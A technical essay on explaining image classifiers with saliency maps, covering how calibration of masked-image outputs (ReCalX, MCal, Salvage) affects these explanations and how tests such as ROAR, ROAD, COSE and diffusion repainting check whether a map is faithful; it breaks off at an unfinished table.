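A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images to which it gives "heron" a probability of 0.70, for example, 70% should show herons. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, by Decker, Tresp and Buettner, extends this standard to masked images. If $f_S(X)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $Y$ is the true class, the calibration error is

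$$\text{CE}(f_S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid f_S(X))\,\big\|\,f_S(X)\big)\Big]$$

The first distribution inside the brackets gives the true class frequencies among images that receive the same output, and the second is that output. With two classes, a classifier that is always 90% confident on masked images but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 nats.

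Decker and colleagues tested four classifiers on ImageNet with different fractions of each image hidden. When the hidden part was filled with zeros, each classifier's largest error across these fractions was between 0.20 and 0.42 nats. When it was blurred instead, the largest error was between 0.04 and 0.42 nats. The error usually grew as more of the image was hidden, but ResNet50's error was largest when little was hidden.

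They also prove a formula for how calibration affects the importance of regions over a whole dataset. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in the classifier's average loss from revealing $S$, where the loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Then

$$v(S)=D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset)+I(f_S;Y)-\text{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the output with everything hidden is from the true class frequencies. The second is the information that the outputs carry about the true class. Suppose the first term is zero. Outputs based on the head carry 0.40 nats of information with a calibration error of 0.15, and outputs based on the reeds carry 0.30 with an error of 0.02. The head then scores 0.25 and the reeds 0.28, so miscalibration alone has put the reeds first. (The formula requires a fill that makes all completely hidden images identical. A plain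 colour does this but blur doesn't.)

A low calibration error doesn't show that a fill is suitable. One vision transformer's worst error was 0.26 when masked regions were filled with zeros and 0.04 when they were blurred, but the error with blur may be lower because blurring removes so little. A classifier that predicted the overall class frequencies for every masked image would be perfectly calibrated, yet its predictions wouldn't show which regions matter.

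### Changing the classifier

A vision transformer can hide a patch without filling it in. It turns each patch into a separate list of numbers that includes the patch's position, so it can run with some patches left out, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet50 needs the complete grid. Jain and colleagues report that leaving patches out avoids missingness bias and makes debugging more reliable.

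Sridhar and colleagues followed Jain and colleagues in modifying a vision transformer to ignore hidden patches, but had less success. Across three collections of medical images, the bias fell slightly in two and rose in the third. Training on complete images doesn't prepare a transformer for missing patches, so inputs without them may also be unfamiliar, in a different way. Some of the remaining bias may also be the unavoidable shift towards the most common class when evidence is hidden.

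Another option is to retrain the classifier on masked images, so that they become part of its training distribution. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this approach to several earlier papers, including one by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) on the out-of-distribution problem in explanations. In their own version, they cover each patch with probability one half and continue training the classifier on the results. (Researchers also retrain classifiers to test finished maps, which is a separate use.)

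Retraining can change every weight in the network. If the heron's head is hidden and the label is still "heron", the classifier may learn to use reeds that it previously ignored. A map that highlights the reeds is then correct for the new classifier. This is fine if people will use the new classifier, but misleading if the map is supposed to explain the old one.

### One temperature for each masking level

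Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, leaves the classifier's weights alone and adjusts its confidence. It works on the logits, the raw class scores $z_k$ that the classifier converts into probabilities. Temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate classifiers, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before this conversion:

$$f(x;T)_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are two classes and the logit for "heron" is 2 higher than the logit for "crane", the probability of "heron" is 0.88 at temperature $T=1$, 0.73 at $T=2$ and 0.62 at $T=4$. A higher temperature lowers the confidence but never changes which class is most probable.

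ReCalX uses a different temperature for each masking level:

1. Take 200 labelled images that were not used in training, and make ten masked copies of each at every masking level.
2. For each level, find the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on its 2,000 masked copies.
3. When making a saliency map, divide the logits of each masked image by the temperature for its level.

The table shows the calibration error at the worst masking level, before and after correction. The "single temperature" column is ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to unmasked images.

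| Classifier | Fill | Uncorrected | Single temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | Zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | Zeros | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | Blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | Blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | Blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

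ReCalX reduced the calibration error by at least 80% in every row. A single temperature fitted on ordinary photographs increased the error for ViT, a vision transformer, so calibrating on such photographs doesn't reliably help with masked ones. But the single temperature cut ResNet50's average error from 0.224 to 0.060 when masked pixels were replaced with zeros, so much of ResNet50's miscalibration probably had little to do with masking.

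A correction based on the amount hidden can't fix errors that depend on where the fill falls. In the first section's invented example, a grey square over the reeds lowered the "heron" score too far, to 0.55, while a square over the legs left it too high, at 0.75. Both squares cover the same area, so ReCalX gives them the same temperature. If "heron" had only one competing class, no shared temperature could reverse the order of the two "heron" scores, and the map would still rank the reeds above the legs.

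With more than two classes, a temperature can change how masked images rank by the probability of a given class. Suppose "heron" has a probability of 0.42 in one masked image, with the rest spread evenly over ten other classes. In a second image, it is tied with one other class at 0.50. At $T=0.5$, the first probability rises to 0.84 and the second stays at 0.50. The ranking depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability, which may be unrelated to the evidence that the mask removed.

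Decker and colleagues also measured how much the maps for 200 ImageNet photographs change when the photographs change very slightly. They filled the masked parts of the images with zeros. In the table, lower numbers mean more stable maps, and each arrow goes from the uncorrected classifier's result to the result with ReCalX.

| Classifier | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Hiding one region at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
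| ResNet50 | 1.349 → 1.190 | 1.434 → 1.364 | 0.965 → 0.825 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.174 → 0.952 | 1.465 → 1.125 | 0.716 → 0.602 |
| ViT | 1.498 → 1.155 | 1.399 → 1.279 | 1.041 → 0.880 |
| SigLIP | 1.215 → 0.963 | 1.434 → 1.222 | 1.140 → 0.922 |

The maps became 5% to 23% more stable with zeros, and 3% to 13% with blur. Some of the numbers may be copying errors, because when one region is hidden at a time, the uncorrected scores for ResNet50 and SigLIP are each the same to three decimal places with zeros as with blur, which would be a strange coincidence. Stability is also only indirect evidence of accuracy, since a blank map is perfectly stable.

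The other evidence on images is four example maps, which changed substantially after correction and became more concentrated on the object. That may be an improvement, but Carter and colleagues' results on scattered pixels are a reason not to assume so.

### A bound that allows any error

The formula for $v(S)$ describes a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map describes one image. Decker and colleagues therefore give a separate result for single images. Let $\phi$ be the actual map, $\phi^*$ the map from a perfectly calibrated version of the classifier, and $d$ the number of regions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

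$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert\phi-\phi^*\rVert_2^2\;\le\;2\,\text{CE}_{\max}+\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all masks. The left-hand side is the mean squared difference between the two maps.

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the last term is $\sqrt{8\ln 20}\approx 4.9$, so the bound is still about 4.9 when $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is zero. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two scores differ by at most 2 and their mean squared difference is at most 4. The bound therefore holds for any two maps, however badly calibrated the classifier is.

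The last term falls below 4 only when the confidence drops below about 86%. Even at 50% confidence it is 2.4, which allows a typical error of about 1.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. An upper bound also can't show that miscalibration distorts a map, because it only limits how large the distortion could be. The case for ReCalX on single images therefore depends on the experiments.

### An affine map on the logits

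A temperature can't correct the brain-scan classifier's answer of "healthy", because it never changes the top class. MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, can. It applies an affine map to the logits, which means multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant to each:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

Suppose the classifier gives a masked scan probabilities of 0.30 for "tumour" and 0.70 for "healthy". Adding 1.25 to the tumour logit raises the probability of "tumour" to 0.60. The matrix $W$ can do more because it lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. If the hard edges of a grey square often raise the logit for "street sign" in pictures of herons, $W$ can convert some of that rise into a higher logit for "heron".

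MCal learns the correction in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on complete images and record the top class for each.
2. Mask the images at a given level and record the new logits.
3. Find the $W$ and $b$ that make the corrected probabilities on the masked images agree best with the recorded classes.
4. Repeat for the other masking levels, and correct each masked image with the calibrator for the nearest level.

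Each calibrator took at most about five seconds to train. MCal needs the classifier's logits but no true labels, because the targets are the classifier's own answers on complete images. With $m$ classes, a calibrator has $m^2+m$ parameters, which is 20 for four classes but about a million for ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that this could lead to overfitting and suggest keeping only the diagonal of $W$ when there are many classes.

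*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* tests MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis), with masked patches filled in black. The table gives the missingness bias, averaged over masking levels, from the paper's anonymous submission draft.

| Method | Brain scans | CheXpert | BreakHis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
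| Average colour as the fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer that ignores hidden patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Single temperature | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Separate scaling of each logit | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

MCal had the lowest bias on two of the three image collections and on all five text and tabular collections. Retraining was better on brain scans. But MCal had an advantage in this comparison because it used a separate calibrator for each masking level, while retraining produced one network for all of them. With a single calibrator, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

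The bias depends only on the top class, which a single temperature can't change, so the single-temperature row should match the uncorrected one. The small differences between them could come from using different random masks. But on MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, the bias is 0.189 without correction and 0.781 with a temperature, which looks like an error.

For the same reason, ReCalX would leave missingness bias unchanged. ReCalX adjusts the classifier's confidence, while MCal can also move probability from one class to another. Because the two methods correct different errors, this doesn't make ReCalX worse than MCal.

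Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the outputs, since a simple correction removes most of it. The low bias scores are weak evidence for this, because a calibrator that assigned classes at random in the right proportions would have zero bias but be useless. Accuracy on masked images is better evidence. At every masking level, it was about as high with MCal as without it, or higher. If the network had lost all information about the tumour, no adjustment to its logits could have recovered it.

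They also report that MCal improves LIME and SHAP on the brain scans. With MCal, the classifier's confidence fell less when only the top-ranked patches were visible, which they take as a sign of better rankings. But it also fell less when the top-ranked patches were hidden. MCal trains the outputs for masked images to agree with those for complete images, so confidence should fall less whichever patches are hidden. A comparison with randomly ranked patches would show whether the rankings themselves had improved.

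### Which classifier the corrected map explains

Decker and colleagues want a correction to leave the mutual information between the classifier's outputs and the true class unchanged, so that the map still explains the original classifier. This condition alone is too weak. Swapping the probabilities of "heron" and "crane" in every output would satisfy it, because the swap can be reversed, but a map for "heron" would then explain "crane". Temperature scaling also keeps the classes in the same order of probability, which is a much better reason to regard the corrected classifier as the same one.

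Keeping the order isn't always desirable, though. If black patches make the classifier predict "healthy" while the tumour is still visible, a method that keeps the order also keeps this mistake. That is appropriate for studying how the classifier responds to scans with black areas, but someone who wants to know which parts of an ordinary scan it relies on should want the mistake corrected, and ReCalX can't do that.

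When a mask hides a heron's head, MCal's training target is still "heron", even if the head was the only evidence. But a well-fitted calibrator doesn't become certain of the heron when the evidence is gone, because its only input is the logits, and it has to apply the same correction to every masked image with those logits. If the classifier called 70% of those images "heron" when they were complete, the calibrator's best output for "heron" is 0.70. If the mask hides everything, its best output is the share of all complete images that the classifier calls "heron".

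Like Frye and colleagues' surrogate, MCal predicts the classifier's output on the complete image from a partly hidden one. The surrogate learns directly from the visible pixels, so it can give credit to features that the classifier ignores. MCal has much less freedom to do so, as the earlier example of two features that are always equal shows. The classifier uses only the first feature, and the input is again (1,1), but hidden features are now replaced with zeros.

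| Visible features | Raw output | Output after ideal correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The value is 1/3 because, with one feature hidden, an output of 0 can come from (0,0) in two ways and from (1,1) in only one. After correction, the Shapley values are 0.58 for the first feature and −0.08 for the second, close to the marginal values of 0.5 and 0 and far from the conditional values of 0.25 each. The second feature gets no positive credit because it has no effect on the logits. Its small negative score is an artefact of correcting every output of 0 in the same way, whichever feature is hidden.

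With many classes, MCal can depart further from the original classifier. If reeds slightly raise the logits for several marsh birds, $W$ can combine these small effects into strong support for "heron" that was absent from the original classifier's output. The map would then overstate how important the reeds were to the original classifier.

The targets cause a different problem on complete or lightly masked images. MCal records only the classifier's top class, so a complete photograph with "heron" at 0.55 has the same target as one with "heron" at 0.99. For complete images, the logits already determine that class, so MCal can keep reducing its loss by making $W$ larger and pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Sridhar and colleagues prove that the loss is convex, so any minimum is the best one, but here there is no finite minimum. Stopping training after 5,000 steps limits the effect.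 Using the classifier's probabilities as targets instead of its top class would avoid the problem.

The draft also notes that the classifier's wrong answers on complete images can cause errors in MCal. This lowers the accuracy but isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation. If the classifier labels a complete photograph of a heron "crane", the saliency map should explain that answer. ReCalX, by contrast, fits its temperatures to the true labels, so its corrected confidence partly reflects how often the classifier is right.

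Either correction can also change the output on the photograph being explained. ReCalX may lower a confidence from 0.80 to 0.70, but it keeps the top class the same. MCal's single-calibrator version is trained on images with about half of their patches hidden, so it could change the top class of a complete photograph. Before reading the map, anyone using this version should check that the top class hasn't changed.

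### Learning the map from masked predictions

All these corrections still require many masked images for each new map. *Salvage* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to produce the map directly from the photograph. The explainer learns from the classifier's predictions on masked images.

For each patch $i$, the explainer produces two lists of numbers with one entry per class, $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. It predicts the classifier's output for any set $S$ of visible patches by adding them up:

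$$u(S)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{+}+\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the sums into probabilities. Training reduces the difference between $u(S)$ and the classifier's output. The saliency of a patch is $\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-$. An earlier method, ViT-Shapley, treated the probabilities as ordinary numbers and fitted them using squared error. Naouar and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole probability distributions.

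Salvage also uses its current scores to choose which patches to hide or show. Random masks often left the classifier's confidence nearly always high or nearly always low, so the explainer had few examples of the other case. Salvage instead picks patches according to their scores. For example, three patches with scores of 0, 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 of being picked first. Half of the masks hide the picked patches, and the other half show only those patches. This balances the examples better, but it also changes which masks count most in the fit, so the scores may no longer be close to the Shapley values of the classifier's output.

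Adding the same number to a patch's scores for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A patch that contributes 2 to "heron" and 1 to "crane" has the same effect as one that contributes 5 and 4. So when there is more than one class score, the training objective alone doesn't determine the map for a single class, though the design of the explainer may favour sensible values. The difference between the maps for two classes doesn't have this ambiguity.

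Naouar and colleagues report that Salvage did better than existing methods on four datasets, including X-rays and a small subset of ImageNet. But if black patches push the classifier towards "healthy", the explainer will learn to reproduce that error, not correct it. The classifier in these experiments had already gone through 25 rounds of training on ordinary images and then 50 on masked ones. The maps therefore explain the retrained classifier, and the retraining has to correct the missingness bias.

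Naouar and colleagues also suggest using the explainer as the classifier, by adding up $\phi_i^+$ over all the patches, and found no major loss of accuracy. The prediction and the map then come from the same network, so it is clear which classifier the map explains. Their claim that the result is fully transparent is too strong. Anyone can see how the patch scores add up to the prediction, but the explainer computes each score from the whole photograph, so a high score on the reeds could depend on the heron standing in them.

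## Testing a map without leaving the training distribution

Any saliency map needs to be checked to see whether it marks the regions the network relies on. The usual check is a deletion test, which runs the network on masked images and so has the same weakness as the methods it evaluates. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* shows photographs whose predicted class changed when randomly chosen pixels were hidden, even though most of the content was still visible. Deletion+ and FIDO's removal test are designed to avoid this problem, but each uses the same detector or generator as the method it evaluates.

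### Retraining on the damaged images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposes remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which makes the masked images familiar by training on them:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the most salient 10% of each image's pixels, for example, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
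4. Train four more networks in the same way and average the results, because accuracy varies from one training run to the next.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels removed.

The new network was trained on images with the fill, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image can't replace. The researchers checked this on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. With ROAR, accuracy stayed level until removal reached the first informative feature, at 75% removal.

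The procedure takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten saliency methods at five levels of removal requires training 250 networks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) therefore used ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10. For three methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Removing the pixels identified by Grad-CAM and several other methods reduced accuracy more.

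The first three maps may still have been right about the original network. The earlier classifier, for example, uses only the first of two identical features, so a correct map marks only the first. If ROAR removes that feature, a new network can learn to use the second and be right every time, so the correct map appears to have found nothing important. A map that marked only the second feature would get the same result. The benchmark paper warns that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR measures how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it describes a particular model. ROAR is therefore much more useful to someone who wants the map to describe the data than to someone debugging a classifier.

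The holes can also reveal the class. If a map traces the heron exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a heron-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly because it is precise. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained on scattered pixels may have had a similar clue.

### Interpolating from the neighbours

In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed remove-and-debias (ROAD), a test that needs no retraining. It resembles the deletion test but uses a fill that should reveal less about the shape of the mask. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) describes this fill, called noisy linear interpolation, as the solution to a system of linear equations based on neighbouring pixels.

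In a simplified version, every missing pixel equals the average of its neighbours. Suppose a row has two missing pixels, $a$ and $b$, between a pixel of brightness 0.2 and one of 0.8. The equations are

$$a=\frac{0.2+b}{2},\qquad b=\frac{a+0.8}{2}$$

and the solution is $a=0.4$ and $b=0.6$. The noise presumably makes the filled area less recognisable by its smoothness.

Interpolation restores a single missing pixel quite well, but it loses the detail in a large missing region. Removing a compact region therefore takes away much more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. This favors maps with broad, smooth highlights. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports such a bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD.

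Vandersmissen and Oramas showed how large the effect can be by blurring the maps from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. The table gives each score on ResNet-50 before and after blurring. Lower scores are better for deletion and ROAD, and higher scores for insertion.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
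| Integrated gradients | 0.059 → 0.134 | 0.500 → 0.550 | 0.292 → 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 → 0.109 | 0.387 → 0.565 | 0.447 → 0.185 |

On ROAD, blurring moved SmoothGrad from last place among eight methods to third. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the classifier, but it can average out noise, so some of the gain may be real. The scores don't show how much. Blurring worsened the Deletion scores of both methods, so whether it helps depends on the test.

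### Changes that the classifier met in training

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) tests saliency maps without hiding pixels. It alters each photograph only in ways also used in training, such as changing its brightness, contrast or sharpness, or shifting, rotating or flipping it. It then checks whether the saliency map changes when it should.

If the predicted class stays the same, the map should stay the same too, apart from moving with the picture. If the class changes, the map should change. They compare maps using the structural similarity index, SSIM, which here runs from 0 for unrelated maps to 1 for identical ones. Consistency is the average SSIM over alterations that leave the class unchanged. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases where the class changes. These cases also include changes to the network itself, because Daroya and colleagues save copies of it during training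 and compare their maps with those of the finished network. The final score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A method with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 0.62. A method that always produced the same blank map would score zero because it would have no sensitivity, despite its perfect consistency.

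Daroya and colleagues compared seven saliency methods on five datasets. Grad-CAM had the best overall score, at 64.7%, followed by integrated gradients at 61.3%, LIME at 60.1% and SmoothGrad at 57.9%. But it scored much lower in some cases, such as 44.0% for a ResNet50 that identified bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad highlights hide small differences between similar classes. Another possibility is that the network relied on the same part of the bird, such as the beak, whichever species it predicted. A correct map would then hardly change with the prediction, which would lower its COSE score.

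COSE doesn't measure whether the highlighted region affects the output. A program could find the main object in each picture and colour it with a pattern assigned to the predicted class. Its maps would score well because they would move with the object and change with the class, even though the program uses no information about how the classifier reached its answer. COSE can detect an unstable map, but a good score isn't evidence that the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier relies on. COSE also keeps only the test within the training distribution, so a method like LIME still has to mask the image to make its map.

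### Repainting towards the second-ranked class

The test in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the salient region as a specified class. For example, if the classifier's top prediction for a photograph is "heron" and its second is "crane", the test repaints the salient patches as a crane and checks whether the top prediction changes to "crane". With a plain fill, the prediction might change to "jigsaw puzzle", and an ordinary test could count that as a success.

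The full procedure is:

1. Find the classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. For each class, generate 20 pictures from its name and keep the class if the classifier recognises at least half of them. This kept 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.
2. Select test photographs whose second-ranked class is among those kept.
3. Make the saliency map and reduce it to patches 16 pixels wide.
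4. Mask the most salient 10% of the patches and have Stable Diffusion repaint them, with the name of the second-ranked class as the prompt.
5. Run the classifier. If its first choice isn't now the former second choice, the score is zero.
6. If it is, make a new saliency map for that class on the repainted picture and calculate the weight $w$ below, which becomes the score.
7. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50%, and average the scores over all photographs at each level.

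$$w=\frac{|T'\cap(T\cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

Here $M$ is the repainted area. $T$ contains the pixels most salient for the second-ranked class in the original photograph, and $T'$ contains those in the repainted one. If 70% of $T'$ lies in $M$ and another 10% lies in $T$ but outside $M$, the score is 0.8. The weight is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change of class.

The paper compares this test with three that use simpler fills. For each test, it scales all the saliency methods' scores to run from 0 to 1, then measures how far their average is from a random map's score.

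| Fill used by the test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean of each colour channel | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting best separated the methods from the random map on the three convolutional networks, but not on the transformer. A large separation is desirable, but the scaling can exaggerate it. If three methods scored 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 and the random map scored 0.40, the scaled separation would be 0.67, even though the original scores are almost the same.

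The AlexNet result also shows that the specific target class can't explain all of the advantage. That network only distinguishes cats from dogs, so any change of answer is a change to the second-ranked class. The improvement there must come from other parts of the test, such as the painted content, the patches or the weight. Without the weight, the methods' scores were closer together.

The weight depends on the saliency method under test, which creates a loophole. If a method always marks the centre of the picture, the test repaints the centre and the method marks it again. $T'$ then equals $M$, so the weight is 1 whenever the class changes. The class would probably change often, since many photographs have their subject in the centre.

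A random map may also be too weak a baseline. Its scattered patches leave no room to paint a crane, while a compact map leaves a hole large enough for one. The classifier might then label the picture "crane" because of the painted crane, even if it never used the original pixels there. Repainting a compact region in a random position would be a fairer comparison.

The simpler tests ranked SmoothGrad first on all the convolutional networks, while the repainting test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. According to the paper, SmoothGrad's scattered highlights make the plain fills especially disruptive. That is plausible, but the repainting test may also underrate SmoothGrad, because averaging a scattered map into patches removes much of its detail.

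In a study with 22 participants and 656 responses, people overwhelmingly preferred the maps that the repainting test ranked first when that test and a simpler one disagreed. They chose the map that best fitted the picture and the predicted class, so the result, like Qiu and colleagues', concerns human expectations more than accuracy.

The paper acknowledges that the test covers only explanations of the classifier's top prediction, works only if Stable Diffusion can generate images of the second-ranked class, and is slow on large datasets. It suggests training the generator further and says faster diffusion models should reduce the running time.

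### When repainting adds the evidence

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a classifier that estimates whether customers' review photographs on an online marketplace are real or AI-generated. People can use fake pictures of damaged goods to claim refunds there. They couldn't test the classifier's saliency maps by repainting with a diffusion model, because this would add the same traces that the classifier detects.

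An alternative is paired-source replacement, which can be used when someone has edited a photograph with an AI tool and the original still exists. The test replaces the region highlighted by the map with the same region of the original. Suppose a customer has added a crack to a picture of a mug. If the map highlights the crack, copying back the original pixels removes it without generating anything new. If the map highlights the table instead, copying back the table changes almost nothing, and the map gets no credit.

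This works only for edited photographs, since a fully generated image has no original. It also measures the detector's reliance only on what the edit changed. If the detector flagged the picture because of an unedited shadow, the replacement would contain the same shadow. The edits also spread beyond the region that the tool had been asked to alter. In the median picture, 17.5% of the changed area was outside that region.

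Kuturin and colleagues say they adopt paired-source replacement, but they compute every faithfulness score they report by blurring the highlighted region or, as a check, filling it with the mean of each colour channel. Their results therefore don't show how well paired-source replacement works, and are more informative about the choice of controls.

The study includes three trivial maps that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges in the picture. The researchers remove regions in order of saliency and measure the average fall in the detector's score. A method passes if the 95% interval for its advantage over the random map is entirely above zero. The table shows selected results for 200 edited photographs. Pixel precision measures how well a map's ranking separates edited pixels from the rest, and a pointing hit means the map's highest score lies in the edited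 region.

| Map | Advantage over random when removed | Pixel precision | Pointing hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| Centre | 0.037 (not clear of zero) | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edges | 0.015 (not clear of zero) | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| OCCLUSION | 0.176 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 | 42.0% |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.138 | 24.0% |

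Attention rollout follows how a transformer mixes information between patches. Kuturin and colleagues developed the last two methods. Of the fifteen real methods, twelve passed on the edited photographs and eight passed on 60 fully generated pictures. RISE and OCCLUSION did best on both sets, but this comparison favours OCCLUSION because the researchers used blur to make its maps and to test them. The centre map did worse than random on the generated pictures, where the evidence probably isn't concentrated in one object.

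Whether any method passed depended on the detector. With an earlier version that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no method measurably outperformed the random map. That detector's output hardly changed in response to the edits, so there was little for a map to explain. RISE had a related problem even with the later detector, because only five of its 200 maps contained a positive score.

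On the earlier detector, changing the test's fill from blur to the channel mean also reversed the sign of some results. For one method, the average advantage went from −0.755 to 2.359. Both intervals include zero, and with the channel mean the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 pictures, because a few pictures with very large values had raised the average. The sign change is a good reason to try more than one fill, but it doesn't prove that the two fills favour different methods. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat the check on the later detector.

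### Why localisation is not enough

The same table shows why a localisation score doesn't measure faithfulness. The edge map has the most pointing hits of the seven, but it doesn't depend on the detector. Pool decomposition passes the removal test, yet its pixel precision is below that of random noise. The centre map does well because the edits tend to be near the centre, and its lead grows with the size of the edit.

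A localisation score can still be useful when the goal is to find an object or an edit. Kuturin and colleagues offer their region ensemble for this purpose and say they don't regard it as an explanation. Overlap with the edited region doesn't show that the detector relied on the edited pixels. A compression trace spread over the whole picture could produce the same verdict, and the first version of their detector had learnt to separate real from generated pictures largely by file format.

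### Whether the tests agree

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared several tests on maps that eight saliency methods produced for ImageNet photographs. For each method, they calculated rank correlations between the scores that different tests gave its maps. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the maps in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Tests compared | Correlation on ResNet-50 |
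|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 |
| Pointing game and any other test | −0.30 to 0.09 |

They conclude that insertion and deletion imply opposite notions of a good explanation. They also suggest that plain deletion may be an acceptable substitute for ROAD, which is much slower because it has to solve equations.

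These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare different photographs. A photograph that the classifier is more confident about tends to have a higher curve in both the insertion and deletion tests, even if its map is no more accurate. A high curve is good for insertion and bad for deletion, so confidence alone can make the tests appear to disagree. It can also make deletion and ROAD appear to agree, since a low curve is better in both.

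Comparing methods on the same photographs removes most of this problem. If we rank the eight methods by their average scores in the paper, insertion and deletion still correlate negatively (−0.62), but ROAD now correlates positively with insertion (0.90) and negatively with deletion (−0.33). Eight methods are too few for precise estimates, but these figures are a reason not to substitute deletion for ROAD when choosing between methods. The earlier blurring results support the same conclusion, because blurring improved insertion and ROAD but worsened deletion.

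Insertion tests whether a region is sufficient for the classifier's answer, and deletion tests whether it is necessary, so the two can disagree without either being wrong when the evidence is redundant. Both tests are harder to interpret when the images they produce are unlike the training data.

The pointing game's weak correlations are some evidence against localisation scores, but weaker than they seem, and the edge map is clearer evidence. Between 80% and 93% of the maps scored a hit in the pointing game, depending on the method, and a score that is nearly always the same can't correlate strongly with anything.

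Newer work has not settled which test to trust. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* finds that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. It recommends reporting the assumptions behind each map, which would make the disagreements easier to trace but wouldn't show which map is right.

### A short checking procedure

The following checks don't require a new network or a hand-labelled dataset:

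1. Confirm that the classifier responds to the content in question. If its output is almost the same for every altered picture, the test can't rank maps.
2. Remove the most salient region with several kinds of fill, such as a plain colour, interpolation and generated content. Look at the filled pictures to see whether the generator has restored the object or added another one.
3. Remove equally large regions chosen by trivial maps. Include a centred blob and a compact region in a random position, as well as scattered random pixels.
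4. Subtract the trivial map's result from the real map's for each photograph, and calculate an interval for the average difference. Near-copies of a photograph should count as one.
5. Use a different generator or detector from the one that made the map. If the method used LaMa, for example, test it with a diffusion model, and if it used an inlier score, leave that score out of the test.

A hypothetical result for a map of the heron shows how to read these comparisons. Each number is the average drop in the probability of "heron".

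| Fill | Map under test | Compact random region | Difference |
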